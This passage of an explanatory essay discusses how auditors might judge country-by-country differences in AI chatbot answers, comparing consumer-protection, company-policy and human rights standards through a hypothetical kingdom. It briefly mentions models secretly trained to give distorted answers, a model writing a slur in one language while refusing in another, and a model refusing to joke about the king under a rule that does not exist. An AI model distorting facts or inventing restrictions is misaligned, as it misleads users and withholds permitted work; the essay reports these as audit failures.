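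AI companies could fill part of this gap themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for users' prompts and replies they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. These numbers only cover requests for users' data, so they don't show how often a government asked for different answers. OpenAI also has a published policy on requests to remove or restrict content. In it, the company says it considers human rights and may tell the user about a request unless the law forbids it. This wording allows OpenAI not to tell the user even when it legally could.

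Developers can also audit themselves. In Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning specialist at Esade Business School, suggests that developers test their models in many languages and avoid treating thousands of copies of one government's story as thousands of independent sources. Developers can correct for these copies only while preparing the training data, which they can examine better than any outsider can.

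### Which differences are legitimate?

An audit can measure a difference between countries precisely without showing that anything is wrong. An AI tutor should give 112 as the emergency number to students in Estonia and 911 to students in Texas, but an audit that counted every difference as a failure would penalize it. Auditors need a standard for which differences are acceptable, and there is no agreed standard.

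In the United States alone, two very different standards were under discussion in July 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Under the policy, the Commission would compare a model's answers with what consumers reasonably expect. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law, which strongly protects political criticism. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Calvert (2026) calls the consumer standard "amorphous" and notes that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical. Calvert thinks the Board's findings deserve more attention because they come from actual tests.

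The choice of standard can reverse an audit's verdict. Suppose someone in the kingdom asks whether anyone has accused the king of taking bribes from bridge builders. The law forbids repeating such accusations, so the chatbot leaves them out and says so.

- **Consumer protection:** The answer might pass, because the company isn't hiding the omission.
- **OpenAI's published policy:** The answer would pass, because the policy allows legal omissions if the company marks them.
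- **Human rights law:** The omission would still be a problem, because the kingdom's law punishes legitimate criticism. The notice only makes the restriction visible.

Consumer expectations are an especially poor guide for audits in a country with strict censorship. People who have never read criticism of their king may not expect any from a chatbot, so a censored model would pass the audit more easily where the government has censored the press more thoroughly.

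Human rights law is a better basis for judging political restrictions, but many governments won't accept the result. The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime, though many of them don't actively enforce laws against insulting the authorities. China has never ratified the main treaty the Board relies on, and Saudi Arabia has not joined it, so either government could dismiss an audit as applying foreign rules.

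The lack of agreement is a good reason to separate measurement from judgment. The auditor can first report what differed, which cause the test points to and whether the company had disclosed it. The auditor can then judge the differences against the company's own behavior policy, which the company can't easily reject as a foreign standard. But a company could meet that standard by writing a policy that permits whatever a ministry wants, so the auditor should also apply human rights law. If the auditor publishes the replies along with the judgments, readers who reject one standard can still apply another.

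An auditor can ask a company to fix some failures without first settling this dispute over what people in the kingdom should be allowed to say about the king. If a model writes the slur against reed cutters in the kingdom's language but refuses to in English, it breaks the company's own rule in one of the two languages. A model also departs from the company's rules if it refuses to joke about the king because of a rule that doesn't exist.
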